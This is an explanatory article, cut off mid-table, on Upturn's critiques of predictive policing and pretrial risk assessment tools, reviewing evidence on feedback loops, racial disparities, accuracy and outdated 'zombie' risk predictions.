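# Harlan Yu and Upturn on predictive policing and pretrial risk assessment

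## Who are Harlan Yu and Upturn, and how do these prediction tools work?

Upturn is a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, D.C., that studies how technology affects people's access to housing, credit, work and fair treatment by the police and courts. Harlan Yu, a computer scientist, founded it with David Robinson in 2011 and led it until 2026. Two of its publications examine statistical forecasting in American criminal justice. "Stuck in a Pattern" (2016) is about predictive policing, which uses these forecasts to decide where police should patrol or whom they should watch. "Danger Ahead" (2018) is about pretrial risk assessment tools, scoring formulas built from past cases that estimate how likely an accused person is to miss court or be arrested again while free before trial. Upturn worries that both kinds of forecast, because they are based on records from an unequal system,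 will perpetuate its racial disparities and perhaps deepen them.

### Who wrote what

Upturn started as a consulting firm that advised nonprofits and foundations on technology policy, including surveillance, voting and consumer privacy. It says it became a nonprofit in 2017, so "Stuck in a Pattern" dates from its consulting years and "Danger Ahead" from shortly afterwards.

Yu holds a doctorate in computer science from Princeton, according to *Harlan Yu*, the FrameWorks Institute's board member biography. Before Upturn he worked on open government, consumer privacy and electronic voting. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society lists Google, the US Department of Labor and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, among his earlier employers. In October 2025 Upturn announced that he would step down in June 2026. His successor is the sociologist Tina M. Park, who previously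 ran inclusive research and design at the Partnership on AI. Upturn set 11 May 2026 as her first day as executive director.

Yu headed Upturn, which published the two works, but he wrote neither. He testified in March 2017 as Upturn's "Principal", and the 2018 tax filing on ProPublica's site lists him as president and executive director. Upturn's list of publications credits both works to Robinson and Logan Koepke. In *Predictive Policing Is Happening Now*, an essay Upturn published the same day as the 2016 report, Robinson called himself the report's lead author.

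Most of Yu's writing about the police concerns equipment other than prediction tools, mainly body-worn cameras and tools that copy the contents of a phone. In *DC Council Testimony on the Police Budget and Surveillance Technologies* (2020), he asked the District of Columbia to significantly cut spending on police surveillance technology in general. He came closest to a personal statement on predictive policing in *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*, where Robinson and Yu (2014) wrote with their colleague Aaron Rieke that maps of likely crime locations had "proven highly effective in reducing crime". In the same sentence, they warned of an "echo chamber effect". Police detect more of the offences that happen where they already patrol heavily, so their statistics can overstate how concentrated crime is, which can bias where they send officers next. This is usually called a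 feedback loop, because a forecast directs police activity and the records of that activity shape the next forecast.

Upturn repeated the warning in its later work, but not the praise. By 2016 Robinson and Koepke thought that such systems might not make anyone safer. Upturn's publications on pretrial tools are under Koepke's and Robinson's names rather than Yu's, so the arguments are best credited to them and to Upturn as the publisher.

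### How police forecasts work

Predictive policing has no standard definition. Upturn's staff borrowed a working definition from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, when they compiled *Predictive Policing Systems*, an inventory of the products then in use in the United States. The definition covers any quantitative technique that identifies likely targets for police intervention, whether to prevent crimes or to solve them. Place-based systems forecast where and when crime will occur, while person-based systems score individuals by their estimated risk of committing or suffering violence. Person-based systems got much of the public attention, but Upturn found that most systems in the field were place-based.

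PredPol is the best-known place-based system. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed it from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks, according to a summary of The Markup's reporting at the Community Resource Hub. The software treats crimes much like tremors, each of which makes another more likely nearby and soon. It uses a police department's record of past crimes but does not use race, a point The Markup (2021) quotes the company making in its own defence. It predicts crimes at particular places, and the department can use these predictions to plan patrols. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) describes neighbourhoods for which the software predicted crimes every day, sometimes several times a day, and a few that received more than 11,000 predictions over the years of data its reporters obtained.

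"Past crimes" can refer to different kinds of records. Almost no vendor told Upturn's researchers which records its product used, including whether it counted arrests or only calls for service. A call for service usually starts with a resident, whereas a drug arrest often starts with an officer who happens to be nearby. A system that learns from drug arrests therefore has very little protection against the feedback loop, while one that learns only from reported burglaries has some, since residents will report many burglaries wherever police patrol.

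Claims of accuracy were just as hard to pin down. One vendor advertised that it could predict more than twice as much crime in every city it had looked at, without giving the baseline. (Twice as much as an experienced crime analyst with a map, or as a random guess?)

The software also doesn't specify what officers should do once they arrive. In principle, a department could respond to a forecast by arranging for a social worker to visit or a crew to repair the street lights. The designers promise that officers' presence at the hot spot will deter crime. Robinson read every account he could find of how departments were using their forecasts, and concluded in his 2016 essay that police did more enforcement in the forecast areas and seldom changed their tactics. His conclusion is an advocate's reading of thin public accounts, not a measurement. Upturn's inventory notes that a forecasting system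 is less visible to the public than a body camera, since it may be just another program on an analyst's computer at headquarters. Line officers do not always know that it shapes their patrols.

Chicago built the most prominent person-based system, the Strategic Subject List, widely known as the "heat list". Police began using it in July 2013, when it flagged about 400 residents as the most likely to shoot someone or be shot. The city never published a full description of the inputs. Robinson and Yu compiled those that journalists had reported: arrests, warrants, parole status, weapons and drug charges, whether the person or an acquaintance had been a shooting victim, and the criminal records of acquaintances. The program's designer, Miles Wernick of the Illinois Institute of Technology, denied that it used racial or neighbourhood information.

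Chicago police used the list to help decide whom to visit at home. Officers visited, or the department sent a letter, to offer social services such as job training and to warn that people with certain prior felonies face longer federal sentences. Some people on the list were not under investigation. Mayor Rahm Emanuel said that after 60 such interventions, none of the people notified had been involved in a new felony arrest. That figure shows little by itself because it includes no comparison with similar people whom the police did not contact.

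The list also grew far beyond its first 400 names. When the city released data in 2017, Brianna Posadas of Upturn counted almost 400,000 people on it, almost 290,000 of whom had scores that the police department said would bring more scrutiny. Age was the most important factor in a person's score. A list that large no longer identifies a small group at exceptional risk, however accurate the ranking at the top is.

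Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Santa Cruz and Oakland banned predictive policing soon afterwards.

### How a pretrial score works

The second kind of tool is used after an arrest, when a judge must decide what happens to the accused person while the case is pending. The case can take months, and the law still presumes the person innocent. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* (2023), by the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), lists the judge's main choices as releasing the person outright, setting financial bail or ordering detention. A judge may also attach conditions to release, such as supervision.

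Money bail is a sum that an accused person must pay or guarantee to go free before trial. Its effect depends as much on the person's means as on the judge's view of the case. Bail of $2,000 that a defendant with savings could easily pay can keep a poorer one in jail. Those who stay in jail may lose jobs and contact with their families, and they face pressure to plead guilty even if they are innocent.

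Preventive detention is more direct, because the judge jails the accused person before trial, with no option of release, based on predicted danger or flight. The Supreme Court has called liberty the norm and detention before trial the exception, and most jurisdictions allow it only where the risk is high. Preventive detention requires a prediction, and money bail usually involves one too. For most of the history of bail, that prediction was the judge's hunch. Supporters of pretrial tools want to replace the hunch with a number, which they believe will be less biased and will make most defendants look safer.

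Under the law, a judge must consider whether a defendant will flee or hurt someone, but most tools forecast rearrest and failure to appear, which means missing a scheduled court date for any reason. Robinson and Koepke (2019), in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, stress that these outcomes are very different from flight and violence. Very few people who miss a court date have left town. They missed a bus, could not find childcare or misread the schedule. Only a minority of rearrests involve an allegation of violence. Some tools come closer to the legal question. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, includes a separate forecast of arrest for a violent crime. None of the tools forecasts flight, because the available court data show only that a person was absent.

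Developers build a tool of this kind in four steps.

1. They collect past cases in which judges released the accused person, and note both the facts known at the time of the decision, such as age, earlier convictions or another pending case, and what happened afterwards.
2. They use a statistical method to estimate how strongly each fact went along with missed court dates or new arrests, and turn the estimates into points.
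3. They add up the points. If *x* is 1 when a factor applies to a person and 0 when it does not, and *w* is the number of points for that factor, the score is *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ*.
4. They divide the range of scores into a few categories and report how often the past defendants in each category failed.

Most of the tools that Koepke and Robinson examined in *Danger Ahead* used regression for the second step. Regression is a long-established technique that finds the set of weights that best fits past outcomes. These tools made little use of machine learning, in which software searches for complicated patterns that nobody specified in advance. The result is a checklist that a defence lawyer with the scoring sheet can add up by hand. Nobody outside the police could do the same with Chicago's heat list. The weights stay fixed until someone refits them to newer cases, so a tool can end up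 making what Koepke and Robinson call zombie predictions, which are risk estimates built on data from before a bail reform.

Their main example is the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT), which places accused people in four risk categories. A defendant whose answers add up to 39 points falls in category 3, the second highest. Police rearrested 31 percent of past defendants in that category during the pretrial period, and 23 percent missed court. Because one person can do both, the share with at least one failure is between 31 and 54 percent. Looked at separately, 69 percent were not rearrested and 77 percent missed no court date.

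These percentages describe groups of earlier defendants with similar scores, not the individual defendant in the courtroom. They apply to new defendants only if the tool is well calibrated, meaning that the predicted rates match the rates later observed. In a well-calibrated tool, about 30 percent of the people in a "30 percent" group fail, but the judge can't tell from the score which people those will be.

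Officials also choose where category 3 begins and what should happen to the people in it, because the statistics don't determine either. They make these choices in a decision-making framework, the table that converts a risk score into a recommendation to the judge, such as release, supervision or detention. Two counties could use the same tool, give a defendant the same 39 points and make different recommendations. Robinson and Koepke regard these cut-offs as political choices that the public often doesn't see. In the PSA's highest risk group, 74 percent of people succeed on release, but a judge who sees only the label "high risk" may well assume a lower rate.

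The judge can reject the recommendation, just as a patrol officer can drive past the predicted hot spot, but following a pretrial recommendation has very different consequences from following a place-based forecast. A place-based forecast names no one. It directs police attention to an area, and it harms residents only through what officers do there, such as a stop, citation, or arrest that might not otherwise have happened. Even the heat list, which did name people, initially led to a police visit to their homes. A pretrial score concerns one identified person who is already in custody, and it informs a decision about whether that person goes home.

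## What did Upturn and the civil rights coalition say about predictive policing, and were they right?

On 31 August 2016, the day Upturn published "Stuck in a Pattern", 17 civil rights, privacy and technology organisations issued a joint statement on predictive policing. Upturn helped draft the statement but did not sign it. Upturn and the coalition argued that police records give a distorted picture of crime, so forecasts built on those records would send officers back to neighbourhoods they already policed heavily. They also doubted that the software reduced crime. Researchers have since tested both arguments, though few could see how officers used the forecasts.

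### What they claimed

Upturn found that at least 20 of the country's 50 largest police forces had used a predictive policing system and that at least 11 more were exploring one. Few cities had held a serious public debate first. In the essay Upturn published with the report, Robinson wrote that Chicago was the only place where his team had found any policy on the use of forecasts. Vendors treated their methods as trade secrets and sometimes withheld them even from the departments that bought the software, so outsiders couldn't check the vendors' accuracy claims.

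Upturn recommended more independent validation of the techniques, data that reflect community priorities, more public discussion of the risks and benefits, and informed public approval before any department deploys a system. Community priorities here meant things police seldom measure, such as how often officers use coercion and how crime victims feel officers treated them. A department that tracked these could reward officers for keeping an area safe with less coercion.

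The coalition, which included the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union, was harsher about the police themselves. Its statement, which the ACLU published as *Predictive Policing Today* (2016), lists six concerns:

1. Secrecy prevents an informed public debate. Some vendors sought gag clauses or asked departments to spend officers' time resisting public records requests.
2. The systems ignore community needs, because they focus on the reported crime rate and take no account of trust or excessive force.
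3. They threaten constitutional rights. Police need reasonable suspicion about a particular person before they stop someone, and the coalition argued that a computer's hunch cannot supply it.
4. Police use forecasts mainly to intensify enforcement, when they could use them to direct education, job training or health services.
5. Most departments have not used such tools to anticipate which officers might engage in misconduct.
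6. Nobody monitors the systems' racial impact. The coalition wanted public audits with results for each race and neighbourhood.

The coalition supported some uses of prediction, as its fifth concern shows. Experience in Chicago and elsewhere suggested that police misconduct follows consistent patterns, and offering an officer extra training endangers nobody. The coalition also supported using data to identify people with mental illness for treatment instead of punishment. Upturn likewise thought police could use data to strengthen civil rights.

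Upturn made a weaker claim than the coalition. It saw "significant reason to fear" that the systems might reinforce discriminatory policing, while the coalition predicted that the systems "will further intensify unwarranted discrepancies in enforcement". Wade Henderson, who led one of the signatories, went further in The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights and Tech Advocates Sound Alarm on Racial Bias* (2016), accusing departments of using the tools to "supercharge discrimination". Evidence that forecasts fall mostly on Black and Latino neighbourhoods would be enough to justify Upturn's fear. The coalition's prediction also needs evidence that police then stopped or arrested more people there than they otherwise would have.

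### How the feedback loop works

Suppose two areas each have 100 offences a month, but police patrol the first more heavily and record 20 offences there and only 10 in the second. A forecast based on those records will rate the first area as twice as dangerous. The department then sends extra patrols there, and officers record 30 offences the next month. The first area now has three times as many recorded offences as the second, although both still have the same amount of crime. The new figures then go into the next forecast.

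PredPol's developers published a formula that shows where the records come in:

*λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))*

Here *λₙ(t)* is the expected rate of crime in map square *n* at time *t*. The background rate, *μₙ*, comes from the past year's records for that square. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime in the square, which occurred at time *tᵢ*. The boost starts at *θω* and fades at a rate set by *ω*, and in total it adds *θ* to the expected number of later crimes. An offence that police never record adds nothing to either term.

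In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) used a model to show mathematically why predictive policing can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. They also showed that changing the inputs can stop this feedback loop, so a careful developer could avoid it.

PredPol's defenders reply that its inputs already avoid the problem. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, argued that most place-based systems use crimes reported by the public, such as burglary and robbery, rather than arrests, so any feedback loop would lead police to places where residents are calling for help. Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler co-founded PredPol. The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, made much the same argument to The Markup in 2021.

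The coalition had anticipated this reply and included reported crimes and 911 calls among the data it considered biased. Victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to police in 2022, according to federal figures cited in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). An earlier federal report found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report a crime than white and wealthier ones. If victims report 60 of 100 burglaries in one area and 40 of 100 in another, a forecast based on those reports will predict three burglaries in the first area for every two in the second, even though both had the same number.

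But that gap need not grow, because extra patrols do not automatically lead more victims to call. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, noted that earlier research on feedback loops concerned crimes that police discover, and has limited implications for systems built on victims' reports. The vendor's reply therefore answers the charge of a runaway loop better than the charge of bias. The reply also depends on how departments set up the software. PredPol said it told customers not to forecast offences that involve officer discretion, but The Markup found almost 9,600 predictions of drug offences in Piscataway, New Jersey.

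### Did the forecasts reduce crime?

In 2016, Upturn knew of two rigorous American evaluations of predictive policing by researchers with no stake in its success. RAND had conducted both, and neither found a safety benefit.

One was in Shreveport, Louisiana, where police built their own model to estimate the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. In 2012 three districts sent overtime patrols to the squares with the highest predicted risk, while three similar districts sent theirs to places where property crimes had recently clustered. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of RAND (2014), in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, found no statistical evidence that crime fell further in the districts with forecasts.

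With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Police also carried out the plan unevenly. Commanders never held the monthly meetings meant to set a common strategy, and the hours devoted to the project fell by more than 60 percent. During the first four months, when effort was highest, two of the forecast districts had 35 percent less property crime than their comparison districts, but the difference did not last. Because both groups ran extra patrols, the trial provides little evidence about whether patrols work. It tested whether a forecast improves on an ordinary map of recent crimes, and found no sign that it does.

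The other evaluation, *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), studied an early version of Chicago's heat list, which was meant to help prevent shootings. It compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or killed, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects in open cases. They matched people statistically instead of assigning them at random, so unmeasured differences could explain some of the result.

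The software's best result comes from its developers. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) reported trials in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department over a total of 510 days. The algorithm and a police analyst each marked 20 boxes, 150 metres on a side, for officers to patrol when they had time. Each day officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing that there were two kinds. The researchers estimated that 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes prevented about one crime. At average patrol levels, that means 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4 percent fewer than they would expect without those patrols. Their estimate for the analysts' boxes was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

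The trial doesn't show that the algorithm beat the analysts. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the gap between the two estimates is smaller than its own standard error, and Brantingham and colleagues later conceded that the data were too imprecise to establish a difference. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, which rates the programme "Promising", nevertheless describes the 7.4 percent as an improvement over analysts' patrols.

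The 7.4 percent figure is open to doubt because the researchers randomised the maps but not the time that officers spent in the boxes. Officers have more free time on days with less crime, so some of the apparent effect may come from quiet days allowing more patrol. Five of the seven authors disclosed ties to PredPol as founders or advisers.

A university-led trial in Philadelphia avoided that conflict of interest. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups and used HunchLab, a rival product, to pick small areas at high risk of crime. Officers in the first group were only told about these areas at roll call. The second group also assigned a marked car to patrol them, the third assigned an unmarked car, and the fourth carried on as usual. Over three months, the marked cars reduced property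 crime in the forecast areas to 31 percent below the expected number. The other tactics made no meaningful difference, and a separate three-month test on violent crime showed no clear benefit.

Crimes in areas that small are so rare that even a 31 percent reduction is hard to distinguish from luck. *Was the pope to blame?*, a follow-up paper, describes the experiment as having worked "practically, but not statistically". The experiment also had no group in which marked cars patrolled places chosen by an analyst, so the result is better evidence for visible patrols than for the software. Criminologists already had good evidence that patrolling hot spots reduces crime.

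Upturn's cautious wording, that the tools "may not make anyone safer", has held up fairly well. Patrols guided by forecasts sometimes do reduce crime, but none of these trials showed that they reduce it more than patrols guided by a competent analyst's map, which is the extra benefit a department pays a vendor for. Rigorous studies are also scarce. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a 2024 review of place-based forecasting screened 161 studies and found only six that met its strictest standard.

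### Did they deepen racial disparities?

Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the best-known simulation of the feedback loop. As Lum explained in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), they fed Oakland's records of drug crimes into an algorithm that PredPol's developers had published. They compared its targets with their own estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health and census data. Drug use appeared to be widespread across the city, but the algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, it would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about equal for the two groups.

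The simulation shows what can happen when a department uses the wrong records. It involved no actual patrols or arrests, and it used records of drug crime, which PredPol told customers to leave out. Lum and Isaac also had to assume that people commit drug offences where they live.

The main evidence on actual arrests is a 2018 study by Brantingham and colleagues, who used the Los Angeles trial to compare arrests on the algorithm's days with those on the analysts' days. They found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested, and total arrests in the three divisions did not rise. Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled, from 169 on the analysts' days to 326 on the algorithm's days, after adjusting for unequal numbers of days. Arrests of Black and Latino people there rose from 149 to 294.

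The researchers attributed the increase to the algorithm's success in finding places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that officers became more biased inside the boxes. But people who live in a box are still subject to twice as many arrests, even though the racial balance of those arrests did not change.

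A larger limitation is that the study compared the algorithm with analysts who may already have been sending patrols disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. An algorithm that did the same would pass this test. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and they warned that their result might not hold for a system that used arrests or discretionary offences as inputs.

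Another 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders came closer to Upturn's concern. The researchers estimated that if Indianapolis had used the software, police would have patrolled Latino residents two to four times as much as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. They found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The company told The Markup that it had not adopted the change because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. It also had not given the study to its police customers. This is close to what the coalition meant when it complained that nobody was monitoring racial impact.

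The Markup did its own analysis, using real predictions on a much larger scale. Its reporters obtained 5.9 million predictions made for 38 American police and sheriff's departments between 2018 and 2021, and matched them to census data on areas with 600 to 3,000 residents. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most targeted areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least targeted areas had a larger share of white residents. Poorer households were also more common in the most targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions.

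Across all areas the pattern was weaker than those counts suggest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical correlation between the number of predictions in an area and the Black share of its residents was 0.16. It was 0.14 for the Latino share and −0.26 for the white share. These figures may understate the targeting, because a prediction covers only about one city block. The reporters therefore compared blocks within areas whose population had changed little. In about two-thirds of those areas, the predictions fell most often on blocks with more Black or Latino residents than usual for the area.

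MacDonald called the data erroneous and incomplete. He objected in part that one small department had set up too many shifts and received duplicate predictions. That could inflate the totals for one town, but it does not explain a pattern in 32 jurisdictions. His better argument was that residents of the targeted areas reported more crime. The Markup had no independent measure of crime to test this.

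The reporters also filed more than 100 public records requests to find out what police did with the predictions. Eleven departments supplied arrest data, which showed no strong link between predictions and arrests. Almost none disclosed when officers had visited the predicted locations. The 2021 analysis therefore supports Upturn's fear about where the forecasts fall and its complaint about secrecy, but it does not show that enforcement became more unequal, as the coalition had predicted. The Markup concluded that the software at best reproduced existing policing. Koepke had reached a similar view in a Slate essay, which Upturn summarises as a warning that predictive policing was the status quo under a new name.

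Chicago's person-based list had a starker racial pattern. The Chicago Sun-Times reported in 2017 that 85 percent of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no record of violence. Even if the designer left race out, as he said, the scores could differ greatly by race because arrests and shootings in Chicago did. RAND's finding of more arrests for shootings makes the imbalance more worrying, but RAND studied only the original 426 people, not the hundreds of thousands police scored later.

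### How often were the predictions right?

In 2023 The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol, by then called Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. The reporters counted a prediction as correct if someone reported the predicted type of crime at that location during the shift it covered, which lasted more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate below half a percent overall and 0.1 percent for burglary.

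The Markup's figure is low largely because the software made so many predictions, about 80 a day for a city of 54,000 people that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day. Even a perfect system would have been wrong most of the time. In one Los Angeles division, Mohler and colleagues looked at days when officers were not using the algorithm's boxes. The algorithm marked nearly 4,700 boxes on those days and 46 crimes fell inside them, so only about 1 percent were correct. Those boxes still contained 4.7 percent of the division's target crimes, compared with 2.1 percent for the analyst's boxes and about 1 percent for boxes chosen at random. The Markup's figure has no such baseline, an omission that Upturn criticised in vendors' advertising. The figure also covers only one city and counts only reported crimes.

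A patrol officer, however, cares less about a baseline than about whether anything is likely to happen at the address. Plainfield's police captain, David Guarino, said his department had hardly used the software, if at all. Officers visited 129 of the predicted locations, and officials said those visits were coincidental. The Markup asked the other 37 departments from its earlier investigation whether a prediction had led directly to any arrest, and none could name one. These responses weaken the case for the product, but they also weaken the case that it was driving a feedback loop in those cities, because a forecast can't distort later crime records unless police act on it.

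### What became of the systems

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a competing patrol product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code, but it had owned HunchLab since 2018.

Chicago shut down its list in 2019. The city's inspector general criticised the programme for unreliable scores and for penalising people over arrests that never led to a conviction, according to the R Street Institute. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used a similar list to send deputies repeatedly to people's homes. The office settled a civil rights suit in 2024, paid four residents $105,000 and agreed to end its programme permanently. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that predict offending by profiling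 individuals.

The R Street Institute recently wrote that standalone predictive policing has "largely receded" in the United States, but that prediction remains a feature of larger products. Police now buy it alongside patrol management software or as part of real-time crime centres, which combine camera feeds and other data. A department may therefore use forecasts without buying a product called predictive policing, which makes the practice harder to count than it was in 2016. The institute gives no figure to compare with Upturn's 20 out of 50 departments.

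## Why did "Danger Ahead" argue that bail tools overstate risk?

Upturn's main objection to predictive policing was that police records misrepresent where crime happens. In "Danger Ahead", Koepke and Robinson argued that even accurate court records can mislead a judge if they describe how people behaved under rules the state has since changed. In the five years to 2018, legislators in all fifty states changed their pretrial systems, often to keep poor, low-risk defendants out of jail. Many jurisdictions made a risk assessment tool central to these reforms.

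### How a successful reform makes a tool wrong

Developers build a bail tool from the records of people whom judges released under the old rules. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in its top risk category missed court. The state then starts sending court reminders, supervises more people before trial, and releases defendants sooner, so fewer of them lose a job or a home while in jail. Now perhaps 30 of every 100 miss court. If nobody updates the tool with new data, judges still see the old 40 percent, which "Danger Ahead" calls a zombie prediction.

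If the old failure rate was *p* and the reform prevents a share *r* of failures, the true rate is now *p(1 − r)*. A tool that still predicts *p* overstates risk by a factor of *1/(1 − r)*. In a New York City trial, text message reminders cut missed court dates by 21 to 26 percent, which would make an old estimate about 1.3 times the true rate. The people in that trial had received summonses for minor offences, so reminders may work differently for people who have been arrested and jailed.

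A tool's inputs seldom reflect such changes. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* notes that most items in the three most common tools, including the PSA, are static, meaning a defendant can't change them. An old conviction adds the same number of points whether or not the court now texts defendants before each hearing.

An outdated tool may still rank defendants correctly. If reminders cut everyone's risk by a quarter, the order stays the same, but the tool's percentages overstate the risk. That matters whenever a judge or a policy treats some level of risk as too high for release.

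### The evidence from Colorado and the PSA

Koepke and Robinson compared the tools' projections with what happened later. They took their Colorado figures from *The Colorado Bail Book*, a 2015 manual from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

| Highest-risk group | Projected to miss court | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| CPAT category 4, Denver | 49% | 20–23% |
| CPAT category 4, Mesa County | 49% | 15% |
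| PSA, top failure-to-appear group | 40% | 30% |

The PSA gap is about the size the theory would predict, since a 26 percent reduction would lower a 40 percent rate to just under 30 percent. The PSA's rearrest projections were closer to the observed rates, which also fits the theory, because a text message can get someone to court but has no obvious effect on whether police arrest them.

Colorado's gap is much harder to explain this way. Reminders as effective as New York's best would lower 49 percent to about 36 percent. Reforms would have had to prevent more than half of all missed court dates to reach Denver's figures, and more than two-thirds to reach Mesa's.

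The Denver figures also begin in 2012, before Colorado's new bail law took effect in May 2013, so the law can't explain any gap that already existed in 2012. Denver also placed an unexpectedly large share of its defendants in the high-risk groups, and Koepke and Robinson acknowledged that the cause was unclear. The percentages in the 2014 row of their Denver table add up to 110, so at least one of them must be wrong.

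The scoring rules may be one cause. On nine of the CPAT's twelve items, an unknown answer adds the same points as the risky answer. Those nine items total 53 points, and category 4, the highest, starts at 51, so a defendant about whom officers learned nothing would land in it. Officers can look up some items, such as warrants, but the five about housing, phones, alcohol and mental health treatment depend largely on an interview. Missing answers could have filled Denver's top category with people who were less risky than their scores implied, which would have lowered the group's failure rate even without any reform.

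Judges' decisions could have the same effect, because only released defendants can miss court. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in category 4 would miss court if released. If judges jail 40 of the riskiest, including 35 of those 50, only 15 of the 60 people released will miss court. The observed rate falls to 25 percent, although the defendants' behaviour hasn't changed. A reform that persuades judges to release more of the riskiest people would raise the observed rate.

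The original estimate may also have been poor. The CPAT's developers examined 177 variables for about 2,000 defendants in ten counties and kept twelve. Category 4 held only 8 percent of defendants, or about 160 people at most. Searching that many variables finds some patterns that exist only by chance in that sample, and these tend to exaggerate the difference between the top and bottom groups. The American Jail Association article calls the resulting loss of accuracy in new places "predictive shrinkage".

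### What happened when researchers tested the CPAT again

*Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project* (Terranova and Ward, 2020) tested the CPAT on 3,386 cases from seven counties, including Denver and Mesa. The cases dated from 2015 and 2016, well after the new law, so the sample should show any drop in defendants' risk caused by the reform.

On average, the CPAT understated the risk of missed court dates in this sample. Thirty percent of these defendants missed at least one court date, compared with 18 percent in the original sample. Part of the increase reflects a riskier mix of people, since category 4 held 23 percent of defendants instead of 8. But even with that mix, the original projections imply that only about 24 percent would miss court. For new arrests, they imply 27 percent, close to the 29 percent that police recorded.

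Differences in counting could explain some of this. Terranova and Ward counted every failure to appear in the court records, even when the judge did nothing about it. Only 20 percent of defendants had one that led to a formal sanction such as a warrant. Denver's lower figures might reflect a narrower definition rather than better attendance. Pretrial staff also said that courts sometimes recorded a failure to appear when the defendant was in custody elsewhere or had arrived late.

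The study also measured how well the CPAT ranked people, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who failed had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who succeeded. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The CPAT's AUC was 0.54 for missed court dates and 0.58 for any failure, though a later comparison in the same study gives 0.59 for both.

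With an AUC of 0.54, the four categories can't have had very different rates of missed court. If the rate rose evenly from one category to the next, roughly a third of category 4 missed court, compared with about a quarter of category 1. The original projections were 49 percent and 5 percent. Koepke and Robinson were probably right that the CPAT overstated the risk of the people it labelled most dangerous, but it also seems to have greatly understated the risk of those in the lowest category. A reform that improves attendance should lower the rates in every category, so a poor initial fit better explains this pattern.

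The results looked somewhat better in a second sample, from a pilot in 2018 and 2019. Of 3,757 released defendants, 23 percent missed court. Expected and observed failure matched reasonably well across most scores but diverged at high ones, where errors do the most harm.

Terranova and Ward used the pilot to test a replacement, the CPAT-R, which adds a defendant's history of missed court dates. In the version they recommended, 34 percent of defendants in the highest risk category missed court, compared with 33 and 29 percent in the next two categories and 9 percent in the lowest. For missed court dates, the new tool mainly separates a low-risk group from everyone else.

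A tool's AUC can't show whether it overstates risk, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If developers doubled every estimated risk, the AUC would stay the same. A 2018 revalidation found that the PSA had an AUC of 0.65, which researchers in the field consider good, but this doesn't refute the zombie prediction argument. To check for overstatement, researchers have to compare projected and observed rates group by group, as "Danger Ahead" did.

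### Who decides what a score means?

The second argument in "Danger Ahead" would apply even to a perfectly calibrated tool. Koepke and Robinson argued that officials settle moral questions in the decision-making framework, such as whether a missed hearing should count as heavily as a new arrest.

In Denver, pretrial officers generally recommended release on a promise to return for people in categories 1 and 2, according to NACDL. The CPAT's developers expected 71 percent of people in category 2 and 58 percent of those in category 3 to get through the pretrial period without any failure. The data don't require a county to draw its line between those two rates.

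Officials also can't tell from the score which conditions would help. In Terranova and Ward's focus groups, one pretrial supervisor asked, "once we have the score, what do we do with it?" The supervisor said officers ordered random drug tests for everyone because they had no research on whether the tests worked. Another supervisor used CPAT categories to decide how often defendants must check in, but doubted that the tool was designed for that.

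The article's most striking example is New Jersey, which almost eliminated money bail in January 2017 and began using the PSA with a new framework. Based on the framework's recommendations, officials had projected that for every 1,000 defendants, judges would detain 51 and release 269 without conditions. In 2017, judges detained 181 per 1,000 and released only 75 without conditions.

| Outcome in New Jersey, 2017 | Projected | Actual |
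|---|---|---|
| Detained before trial | 5.1% | 18.1% |
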